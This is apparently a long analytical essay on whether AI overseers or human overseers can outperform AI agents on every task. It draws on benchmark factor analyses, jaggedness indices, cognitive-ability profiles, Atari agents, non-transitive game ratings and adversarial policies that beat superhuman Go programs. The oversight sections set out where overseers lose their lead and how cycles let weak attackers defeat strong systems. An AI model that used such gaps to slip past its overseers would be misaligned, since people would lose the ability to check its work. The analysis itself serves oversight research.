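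Choosing an overseer from the top of a leaderboard is also risky. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by estimated general ability, only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1%, though about 90% of models stayed within the top tenth. Many entries in the sample are variants of a few base models, a weakness they allowed for by modelling who had submitted each entry.

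A smaller and more varied sample suggests a similar structure of abilities. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models from 26 organisations to 109,564 questions on 163 tasks. They then predicted a model's scores on 112 tasks from its answers to a small number of questions on other tasks. The average error was under 7 percentage points with 16 well-chosen questions and under 6 with 128. A method that allowed for several abilities predicted better than one that assumed a single ability.

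These predictions suggest that a few dimensions determine most of a model's performance, even on tasks it has not yet taken. But the tasks were new only to the model being tested. The method had already learned from 55 other models how hard each question was and which abilities it required, and nobody has that information about a task that no model has taken. An error of 6 or 7 points is also large compared with many of the gaps between leading models, so an agent may well outperform an overseer whose predicted score is 5 points higher. Krumdick and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the results hold for them too.

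The smaller dimensions may not match the fields into which people divide work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analyses single questions from MMLU-Pro and finds four main dimensions. They appear to reflect kinds of reasoning used across subjects such as law and physics, including formal calculation in several steps and judgement about a particular case. Hardy and colleagues similarly found that their more flexible structures still fitted well after they assigned questions to benchmarks at random. A developer who appoints one overseer for law and another for physics could therefore end up with two that are weak at the same kind of reasoning.

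### Models can rank in a line and share the same gaps

A general factor describes a population of models, while flatness describes one system relative to a reference. The table gives invented scores for four models and a person.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Reading charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 60 | 12 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 70 | 14 |
| Model 4 | 70 | 80 | 16 |
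| Person | 50 | 60 | 90 |

Among the four models, every pair of tests correlates perfectly, and the first component explains 100% of the variance. Each model scores higher on every test than the models above it in the table. Compared with the person, Model 4 is 20 points ahead at coding and mathematics and 74 points behind at reading charts. Model 4 could oversee the other three models with a lead on every task, but neither Model 4 nor the person could oversee the other with such a lead.

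Principal component analysis cannot detect this gap, because it first subtracts the average score on each test. The models average 13 at reading charts, so a score of 14 becomes 1. If all four models gained 50 points at reading charts, the result would be the same. Including the person in the analysis with the models does change the result, lowering the correlation between coding and reading charts from 1 to −0.13.

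The reverse is possible too. Suppose 20 models all score between 69 and 71 on every test, with random differences between them, and a person scores 50 on each. No general factor will appear, because the models hardly differ in overall level. Yet every model outscores the person by 19 to 21 points on every test, so its profile relative to the person is nearly flat.

Epoch AI, Krakauer, and Ilić and Gignac each find a strong general factor among models, which supports the hope that one model can be better than another at every task. Their results do not show that a model that surpasses people at mathematics will surpass them at everything, or that a person who is better than a model at some tasks will be better at the rest.

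Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) note in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that a population with a high general factor can still contain a few very specialised members. A model built to find security flaws might be one of them, and it would barely affect a factor calculated from thousands of ordinary models. If its developer released hundreds of copies with small changes, the copies could alter the factor so much that the ordinary models looked like the specialists, even though each model's skills were the same as before.

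### Measuring the generality of one system

A measure of generality for a single system should not depend on which other systems are in the sample. The variation in a system's scores across tasks meets this requirement, but Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns* why it is a poor measure. Scores of 6, 6, 4 and 6 vary more than scores of 3, 3, 2 and 3, although each score is just doubled. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a system that solves every easy task and no hard ones will look uneven.

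Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore define generality in terms of difficulty. They call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. To measure how close an agent comes to this, they plot its success rate ψ(h) on tasks of difficulty h. The area under this curve is the agent's capability:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then calculate M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh, which gives more weight to success on harder tasks. Both integrals run over all difficulties from zero upwards. The spread of the curve is

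S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and generality is 1/S. A spread of zero means that the agent solves everything up to a certain point and nothing beyond it, in which case its generality is infinite.

For example, suppose one agent solves all tasks up to difficulty 5 and none that are harder. Its capability is 5 and M is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. Another agent solves a random half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. The agents have the same capability, but the second fails half of the easiest tasks and solves half of those between difficulty 5 and 10, which the first can't solve.

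A fully general overseer with a capability of 6 dominates the steady agent. It does not dominate the patchy agent, which solves half of the tasks between difficulty 6 and 10, while the overseer solves none of them. A fully general overseer would need a capability of 10, twice the patchy agent's, to be sure of dominating it.

If both the overseer and the agent are fully general, the more capable one always dominates, a property that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call agent transitivity. Generality alone is not enough, because equally general agents can differ in capability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the example of one agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and another that is perfect only up to difficulty 2. An average score is not enough either. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at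 trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. People can anticipate the second system's failures much more easily.

The difference between a population's general factor and an individual's generality also appears in real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 maze puzzles and found that no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Yet some people were very general, solving nearly all the mazes up to a certain difficulty and few harder ones.

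They also compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on tasks that involved continuing a series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were among the most capable but were less general than most of the people, because they solved hard series with arithmetic patterns and failed easier ones with other patterns. At recognising distorted images, people were more capable and more general than six neural networks. On another set of tasks, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. All of these systems are much older than today's language models, so the results show what the measure can detect but not how general current AI is.

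These comparisons do provide evidence on whether more capable systems are more specialised, as Spearman's law of diminishing returns would predict. The 2021 paper includes 13 comparisons, covering people, animals and machines, and generality clearly fell as capability rose in only one of them. Hernández-Orallo had earlier tested the law in two populations of artificial agents and found that correlations between tasks were no weaker among the more capable agents.

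The measure is independent of any population only if its scale of difficulty is too. For the letter series, the scale was based on the computation needed to find each pattern. Most professional work has no such scale, so researchers would have to judge difficulty by who fails. In the invented table, if the models' scores set the scale, reading charts is very hard, and the models' failures at it hardly count against their generality. If the person's scores set the scale, reading charts is the easiest of the three tasks, and the same four models fail at an easy task while succeeding at harder ones.

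## How the skills of AI models compare with those of people

Researchers cannot use a general factor calculated only from AI models' scores to compare the models with a human overseer. For that, they need scores from people who took the same tests, and a common unit so that they can weigh a lead in mathematics against a deficit in vision.

### A jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use the spread of human scores as the unit. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human mean μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

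z = (x − μ)/σ

A model with a z of 1 is one standard deviation above the average person, which puts it ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a normal distribution. Morris and colleagues then clip the scores, so any z above 3 becomes 3 and any z below −3 becomes −3. Without this step, a task such as multiplying long numbers, at which a computer may be hundreds of standard deviations ahead, would outweigh all the others. Clipping hides the size of a very large lead but doesn't change who is better at each task.

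The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²/N)

J is 0 for a flat profile, whether the model is well above or well below people on every task, and it cannot exceed 3. Morris and colleagues give an example with two of Google's models. The tasks are AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples.

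| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 6.24 | 64.2% | | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model's z-score was 0.30 higher in mathematics, where few marks were left to gain, and 1.49 higher on the puzzles, so the distance shrank and J fell by about 0.6. Morris and colleagues describe this as Gemini becoming smoother, but they offer the calculation only to illustrate the method.

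Two tasks cannot establish a trend. If we added a third task on which both models were 2 standard deviations below the average person, J would be 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one, so the newer model would look more jagged. J also approaches a fixed value as a model nears the maximum scores on the two tests. A model with full marks on both would have a z of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, which gives a J of 0.47 however uneven its abilities are beyond what the tests can measure.

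The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. The mathematics baseline comes from people who are good at contest mathematics, while the puzzle baseline comes from a broader group. Ordinary adults would solve very few AIME questions, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if compared with them. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. The puzzles also have more than one human average. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gives 77% for online workers. By that figure, Gemini 3 Pro would be slightly below the average person instead of above, though the two groups of people may have seen different puzzles.

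J is useful for oversight only together with the model's level. In this example, the mean minus J is the lower of the two scores, −1.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model is ahead of the average person on both tasks. Dominance depends on the lowest score, which the mean and J no longer determine when there are more than two tasks.

### People are uneven too

Nobody is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues compare models with groups of people. Each group's average has a z-score of 0 on every task by definition. A model therefore counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people in general, even if its raw scores vary widely.

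This can make a model look more unusual than it is, because individual people don't have a z of 0 on everything either. As the previous section mentioned, people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.475, the difference between one person's z-scores on two tests has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.525) = 1.02. About one person in 13 would then have a J of 0.91 or more on two tests, and about one in 300 would have a J of 1.50 or more. By this rough calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's unevenness on these tasks was within the ordinary human range, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be very unusual in a person.

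An overseer is also a particular person or team, who may be better than average at a task. Gemini 3 Pro does better than the average person on the puzzles, but about a third of people would still beat it. Developers can choose overseers from that third, and other people for other tasks.

Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI system with uneven skills may be less dangerous than one with even skills, because it would depend on people to do what it cannot. For example, planning an attack on a computer network takes reasoning, coding and knowledge of the target, and a serious weakness in any of these could stop the plan. They expect the unevenness to last but say it may be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the skills it lacked. People would then have no tasks left at which they outperform the system.

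### A profile of ten abilities

Two tasks are too few to show the range of a model's skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers much more by starting from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on a century of factor analysis. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests of human cognition to measure ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points.

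| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The two averages for GPT-5 given at the start, 58% and 24%, come from this profile, though the first is one percentage point higher than the total here.

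The weakest ability is long-term memory storage, where both models score 0. It covers learning from recent experience, such as recalling what a user said yesterday or applying a format that the user explained last week. Developers can work around the gap by putting old conversations into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of context. An overseer with the same gap could not connect an agent's behaviour today to what it did last month unless somebody had kept a record and supplied it.

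Other totals hide large differences within an ability. GPT-5 earned all the points for recognising speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. Its 3 points for speed came from reading, writing and calculating quickly, and it got none for quick reactions or moving a pointer. In long-term memory retrieval, it got 4 of 6 points for producing ideas fluently but 0 of 4 for avoiding made-up facts.

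*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) compares some of these weaknesses with human scores. Adam Khoja also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. Leading models also did worse than most people on Raven's matrices, a visual IQ test, when given the problems as images. When the same problems were described in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. They could evidently do the reasoning but had trouble seeing the problem. A developer might therefore remove several apparent weaknesses at once by improving vision, and a human overseer could then lose the lead on all of those tasks.

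GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on this profile. It scores at least as high on all ten abilities, higher on seven, and no lower on any of the narrower scores that make up the totals. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) finds a similar pattern in newer systems, whose profiles differ in level but have broadly the same shape. Their strongest abilities include semantic memory, language and social cognition, and their weakest include planning actions and keeping track of unseen objects. If these results hold generally, real models resemble the four invented ones in the previous section, which formed a single ranking but shared a weakness.

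The profile is less informative about people. An ability earns at most 10 points, so a model that recalls facts far better than any adult gets no credit for its lead. An adult with full marks would therefore match or beat every possible model on every ability in the profile. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, full marks represent someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, which many well-educated adults have not.

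In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) address this by placing a model on the distribution of human scores. They would give private tests of ten faculties to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The model would take the same tests under the same conditions, and its score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. They have published profiles of three hypothetical systems but none of a real one, and they consider existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition too sparse for this.

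Percentiles would allow an estimate of how many people could still beat a system at something. If a system were at the median on all ten faculties, and the faculties were unrelated, 99.9% of people would beat it on at least one. At the 90th percentile the figure would be 65%, and at the 99th it would be just under 10%. The true figures would be lower because human abilities correlate positively. Even so, if a system were well above average at every faculty, many people could still be better than it at one or more of them.

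None of the 2026 models has a published profile on Hendrycks and colleagues' framework. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the profile describes the best models of a year earlier. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory if it had suitable software around it, but doubts that it would reach 100%. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in that forecast.

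### Why one scale cannot hold both people and models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number, could in principle include people as test-takers. In its simplest form, such an index gives each test-taker an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty d, and the expected score rises with θ − d. It therefore assumes that, of any two test-takers, the one with the higher θ will do better on every benchmark, apart from chance errors and ties.

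This assumption roughly holds for models, whose scores mostly rise and fall together, but it fails for people. Three volunteers scored 99.9% on VPCT, a test of visual physics that was hard for many models. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions have four options each, highly skilled people answering outside their own field scored 22%, slightly below chance, while the best model scored 94.6%. The index can't fit both tests well, because it would have to rank people above the models that struggle with VPCT and also rank those same models above people.

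A reanalysis of the index published in September 2026 tried both approaches. It put nine human tiers on the scale beside the models. They range from the average person, through skilled generalists and experts in a field, to top performers and committees of experts. For the version with one scale, the analysts had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. To bring those benchmarks back, they gave every test-taker four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark became

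c + (1 − c) · S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities and each a is the benchmark's loading on one of them. S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and c is the score that guessing would earn, such as 0.25 with four options. All loadings are positive, so more of any ability never lowers the expected score.

When the fit uses four abilities instead of a single scale, a person and a model can each be ahead on different benchmarks. The four-ability fit predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did, with an advantage about 30 times its standard error. But in its formula, a strong ability can make up for a weak one within a benchmark, while some work needs every ability at once. The analysts also tried a formula that requires every ability, but their software did not converge on a solution.

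### How the analysts arrived at four axes

The analysts used a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single estimate. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so many gaps, different combinations of abilities and loadings fit the scores equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

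To get a single answer, the analysts required an expert in a field to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on all four abilities, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. These requirements still allowed more than one answer, so the analysts also favoured solutions in which each release in a model family improves on the one before, by more if more time has passed. Contradictory scores could outweigh this preference, but not the requirements.

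The fit might have helped to test whether experts dominate generalists and whether a developer's new model beats its old one at everything, but the analysts assumed both. The results are therefore not independent evidence for either claim. They are more useful for comparing people with models, because neither assumption ranks a person against a model.

The runs then produced the same four axes, which the analysts named after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each. The table gives results from six of the ten runs, with the best models as of the end of August 2026.

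| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, research mathematics | Above every human tier | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Software engineering, paid remote work | About level with skilled generalists | Committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles, visual physics | Above the average person, about level with skilled generalists | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
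| Legacy question answering | Older tests of common knowledge | Below people, on old data | None |

People's lead on the last axis probably means little. Developers last ran its most typical benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90%. No current model has been tested on them, so the analysts left the axis out of their forecasts.

The models' lead in science is better supported, but it covers less than the word "science" implies. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. On GPQA Diamond, experts answering questions in their own field scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. Such tests reward recall across a whole field, so a chemist who knows one part of chemistry well will miss many questions about the rest. As the analysts point out, these scores are weak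 evidence of who would be better at research. A human overseer can also look up facts while checking an agent's work, which would close some of the gap.

### How far to trust the overtaking dates

To forecast when models will overtake people, the analysts took the best model score to date on each axis and extended it in a straight line, at its rate of increase over the last year and a half, until it crossed each human tier. If the dates are right, an expert in a field fell behind models on the scientific axis, where models have been above the human tiers since 2023, several years before falling behind on the fluid axis. In the years between, neither the expert nor the best model is better on every axis.

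Those dates depend heavily on where the human tiers are, which the data do not determine. The other four runs found the same axes and explained the scores equally well, but they placed people an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 units higher on the fluid axis. In those runs, models will soon have passed every human tier at agentic work, but the best models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The analysts report that this difference in placement shifts the overtaking dates by a few months to several years. It is also unclear from current data whether models are already ahead of the average person on all three axes.

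The shortage of human scores explains much of this. The analysts' list has no human scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the Remote Labor Index or GBAEval, the three benchmarks that define the agentic axis. It has human scores on the puzzles and the visual physics test that define the fluid axis, but only from average people and skilled generalists. The experts' position on that axis is therefore based on the rule that they are at least as good as generalists, and on scores from tests that depend only partly on fluid intelligence. The forecast for spring 2027 is about a group whose members had not taken the most relevant tests.

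The published intervals allow for some of this uncertainty. The 95% ranges extend as far as 2035 in the six runs and are mostly much wider in the other four. The analysts also found that their method overstated the uncertainty in individual benchmark scores. But an interval from one group of runs does not account for the possibility that the other group is right, and progress may not follow a straight line over the next two years. Testing experts on the puzzles, and more people on long tasks, would improve the forecasts more than another year of model scores.

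Each axis also averages over many tasks, so a human overseer will probably fall behind on some of them before the date for that axis and on others after it.

### Contrasts in recent models

In 2025 Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that reasons at length, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limit, enough for a gold medal. It answered only 50.1% of questions correctly on ClockBench, a test of 720 questions about 180 clock designs, according to VentureBeat's (2026) report on Stanford HAI's AI Index. People answer about 90% correctly. Reading a clock requires finding the hands, telling them apart, judging their angles and doing some arithmetic, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. Researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images, but the models improved only on familiar designs and still failed with distorted dials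 or thinner hands.

That failure to transfer suggests that clock reading did not improve along with general ability, at least in the models tested. The weakness may not last, since those results are from early 2026 or before and other visual weaknesses have disappeared quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a standard deviation below the average person. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the same test in July 2026, which is 1.46 standard deviations above average by the human figures in Morris and colleagues' example.

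AI models have since moved further ahead in mathematics. About 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, working in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, together solved 35% of a selection from FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the set's hardest tier in September 2026. The size of the lead can't be calculated from these two scores because the problems and time limits differed. Still, few human overseers could check such work unaided.

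The same model's remaining weaknesses are harder to identify. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve, it scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing context. Whether a model does worse than people at a task can therefore depend on the software it runs with. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, although they accept that this is a little like crediting a person with their calculator's abilities.

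When GPT-5.4 was current, Todd judged models worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also considered them worse at dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, at learning from experience over longer than about a week, and at knowing how confident to be. These are his judgements rather than test results, and newer models may have caught up on some of these skills.

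Such skills matter more to a human overseer than clock reading does. Someone who follows an agent's work for months may notice that its explanations have changed, or that a supplier it recommends has let the company down before. An overseer who is still better than the agent only at reading clocks and diagrams can check those parts of the work, but that advantage does not help them judge a proof or a chemical process they do not understand.

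## What game-playing systems show

Every game has a score or a winner, so researchers can compare systems at many skills without relying on anyone's opinion. They have also done this for long enough to see how skill profiles change as systems improve. One of the best records covers video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s.

### Fifty-seven Atari games

In 2015 DeepMind's DQN became the first algorithm to play a large number of Atari games about as well as people. It used the same settings for every game and learned from the screen image and the score. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester on 49 games, measuring how far each beat random play. DQN's margin was at least three-quarters of the tester's on 29 games. Its results varied widely, from about 25 times the tester's margin at Video Pinball to no points at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need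 hundreds of actions to earn the first points.

Dividing the agent's margin by the human's gives the human-normalised score, which puts all games on one scale:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compares several DeepMind systems on a standard set of 57 games. Random play scores 0% and the human benchmark is 100%. The capped mean in the table counts every score above 100% as 100%.

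| | Agent57 | MuZero | R2D2 | NGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human benchmark | 57 | 51 | 52 | 51 |
| Mean score | 4,766% | 5,662% | 4,622% | 3,422% |
| Median score | 1,933% | 2,382% | 1,936% | 1,360% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% | 50% | 64% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 90% | 94% | 95% |

MuZero has the highest mean score, but it falls short of the human benchmark on six games and plays Venture no better than a random player. These weak results barely affect its mean. Its score of 27,469% at Beam Rider adds 482 points to the mean, while raising Venture to the human benchmark would add fewer than two. Agent57 was the first system to pass the benchmark on all 57 games, yet its mean is lower. Neither system is better at every game, since Agent57 is better at the six where MuZero falls short, and MuZero must be better at some others to have a higher mean.

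Agent57 beats the human benchmark at every game, but its profile is not flat because its lead is small at some games and huge at others. Part of this unevenness comes from the games. At Skiing, the human benchmark is so close to the best possible result that a perfect run would score only 108%. At other games, the benchmark may be well below what people can achieve, so beating it does not mean beating the best players.

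Before Agent57, fixing one weakness tended to create another. Never Give Up (NGU) extended R2D2 by adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helped at games where points are rare. But NGU plays Surround about as badly as a random player, while R2D2 plays it perfectly. In Surround, trapping the opponent earns a point and sends the player back to the start, so an agent rewarded for novelty earns more by wandering around. NGU was strong on a different and slightly smaller set of games than R2D2.

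Agent57 avoids this trade-off by learning 32 ways of playing, which differ in how much weight they give novelty and how far ahead they look. A controller tries them and mostly uses whichever earns the most points in the current game. Skiing, for example, requires an agent to look very far ahead, because it learns only at the end of a run how much time it lost by missing gates. R2D2 also beats the human benchmark at Skiing when it is set to look that far ahead, but with that setting fixed it becomes unstable across the other games. Agent57 can use the setting for Skiing alone. This looks more like a combination of narrow problem-solvers, which is how the ensemble hypothesis describes general intelligence, than like a single compact method.

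The last few games also took much longer than the rest. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about two and a half years of continuous play at 60 frames a second, but it needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years, to pass it on Skiing. Someone extrapolating from the first 51 games would have expected it to finish far sooner.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports on MEME, a successor to Agent57 that learns from much less play. After a billion frames each, MEME outscores Agent57 at all of the first 12 games in alphabetical order. But if Agent57 gets 90 billion frames and MEME still gets one billion, each leads at six, although some of those leads are small compared with the variation between runs. Extra practice for Agent57 was therefore enough to end the lead that MEME's better way of learning had given it across all 12 games.

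### One algorithm or one network

Agent57 starts from scratch on each game, so its 57 results come from 57 separate players trained with one learning method. The player that mastered Skiing cannot play Pong. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, was general in the same sense, with one method for all three games but a separately trained network for each. MuZero also trains anew for each game.

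A method like this would let a developer produce a specialist overseer for each task, but the developer would still need to know when to trust which specialist. It does not show that a single overseer can have all the skills at once.

Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, is more relevant to that question. It is a single network that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned to play mainly by imitating specialist agents, each trained on a single task. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, but the specialists it had imitated were still better. Breadth may not explain the whole gap, because DeepMind kept the network small enough to control a robot in real time, and Gato learned from recorded play without practising.

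Sharing a network can lower performance even within one game. NGU used one network to predict both points and its reward for novelty, and the two predictions interfered with each other. In Agent57, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave each prediction its own network. When they recombined the networks, Agent57's capped score on ten difficult games fell by more than 20%. Goldfeder and colleagues warned about this negative transfer, and they also allow for the remedy used here, a system with specialised parts.

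### Cycles within a single game

Scores in an Atari game rank all its players. Games between two opponents have no such score, and one player may do better than another against one opponent and worse against a different one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, and the scissors player beats one who always chooses paper, but the rock player loses to the paper player. This relation is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while A loses to C.

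Elo ratings cannot express this. Under the usual formula, a player rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

The result of every match between the three players is certain. But the players have equal records, so they get equal ratings, and the formula gives each an even chance in every match.

Most contests mix an overall difference in strength with some cycling. The table gives invented average winning margins for three players. Each player's average includes a margin of zero against itself.

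| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | +4 | −1 | +1 |
| Y | −4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Z | +1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

If we use the averages as ratings, X should beat Z by 2 points, but it loses by 1. When we subtract the predicted margins from the actual ones, X leads Y by 3, Y leads Z by 3, and Z leads X by 3, which is again the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. A developer who chose an overseer by rating would choose X, but Y would be the better choice if Z is the agent.

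*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) developed a general method for analyzing such tables. The method separates results into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and extends Elo so that each player has several numbers instead of one (*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, 2023). The extended ratings can represent cycles, but anyone can still distort them by entering copies of a player. Simple averages have the same weakness. If a second rock player enters the tournament, paper looks strongest because it can beat two opponents, although no player's skill has changed.

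Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also proposed Nash averaging, which can be used on a table of agents and tasks too. It treats the table as a game in which one player picks an agent to get a high score and the other picks a task to keep the score low. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix of choices. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads choices most evenly. It then ranks each agent by its expected score on the equilibrium mix of tasks. Adding easy or repeated tasks does not bias the ranking, since a copied task, for example, only shares the weight of the original.

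This method would be very strict if applied to one overseer and one agent. Suppose the score on each task is the overseer's lead over the agent. The player who picks tasks will then always choose the one where the lead is smallest, and that lead also determines whether the overseer dominates. For the overseer and Agent B in the first table of profiles, that task is computer security, and the result is −20.

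*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that the equilibrium may depend on only a few tasks, leaving a large amount of other data unused. Copying a task has no effect, so a developer also can't give an important task more weight by entering it more often. A harmless weakness at chess problems could determine an overseer's rank as easily as a dangerous weakness in security.

### Where cycles are common

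If cycles were equally common at every level of play, a higher rating would do little to help find an overseer that reliably beats an agent. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that cycles are concentrated in the middle. The height of the top represents overall strength, and its width represents the number of cycles at that strength, so it is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends. Very weak players lose to nearly everyone, and nearly perfect players have few weaknesses for opponents to exploit. Players in between can have many different strengths and weaknesses.

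Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a wide class of games has this shape, and they found it in all nine real games they tested. For each game, they sorted strategies into clusters. They found the equilibrium mix of all the strategies, set aside the strategies in that mix as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. If a beginner who loses to everyone joins the three rock-paper-scissors players, the first cluster contains the three players and the second contains only the beginner. A large cluster means that many strategies of similar strength counter one another.

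*JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 records of people playing Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, online. Cycles were strongest among players rated between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The width of the middle also affects training. A program that trains only against its latest opponent may learn to beat rock, then paper, then scissors, without ever getting stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues show that a large enough population of opponents prevents this, and that the number needed depends on the shape of the game. Similarly, an overseer repeatedly retrained to catch an agent's latest trick could fail to improve overall unless it also keeps practising on earlier agents.

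The theory offers some hope for very strong overseers, because few cycles remain near perfect play. But a system can be far better than any human and still be far from perfect.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays well above the level of any human professional when it has enough time to search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs specifically to defeat it. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. By the Elo formula, a 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points.

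Yet the attackers play Go badly. They win by leading KataGo into serious blunders, and they would lose to a competent amateur. The results form a cycle, because KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so they share the weakness. A developer who replaced one such program with another, or combined several into a team, might gain little protection. Wang and colleagues found that human experts could also learn the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

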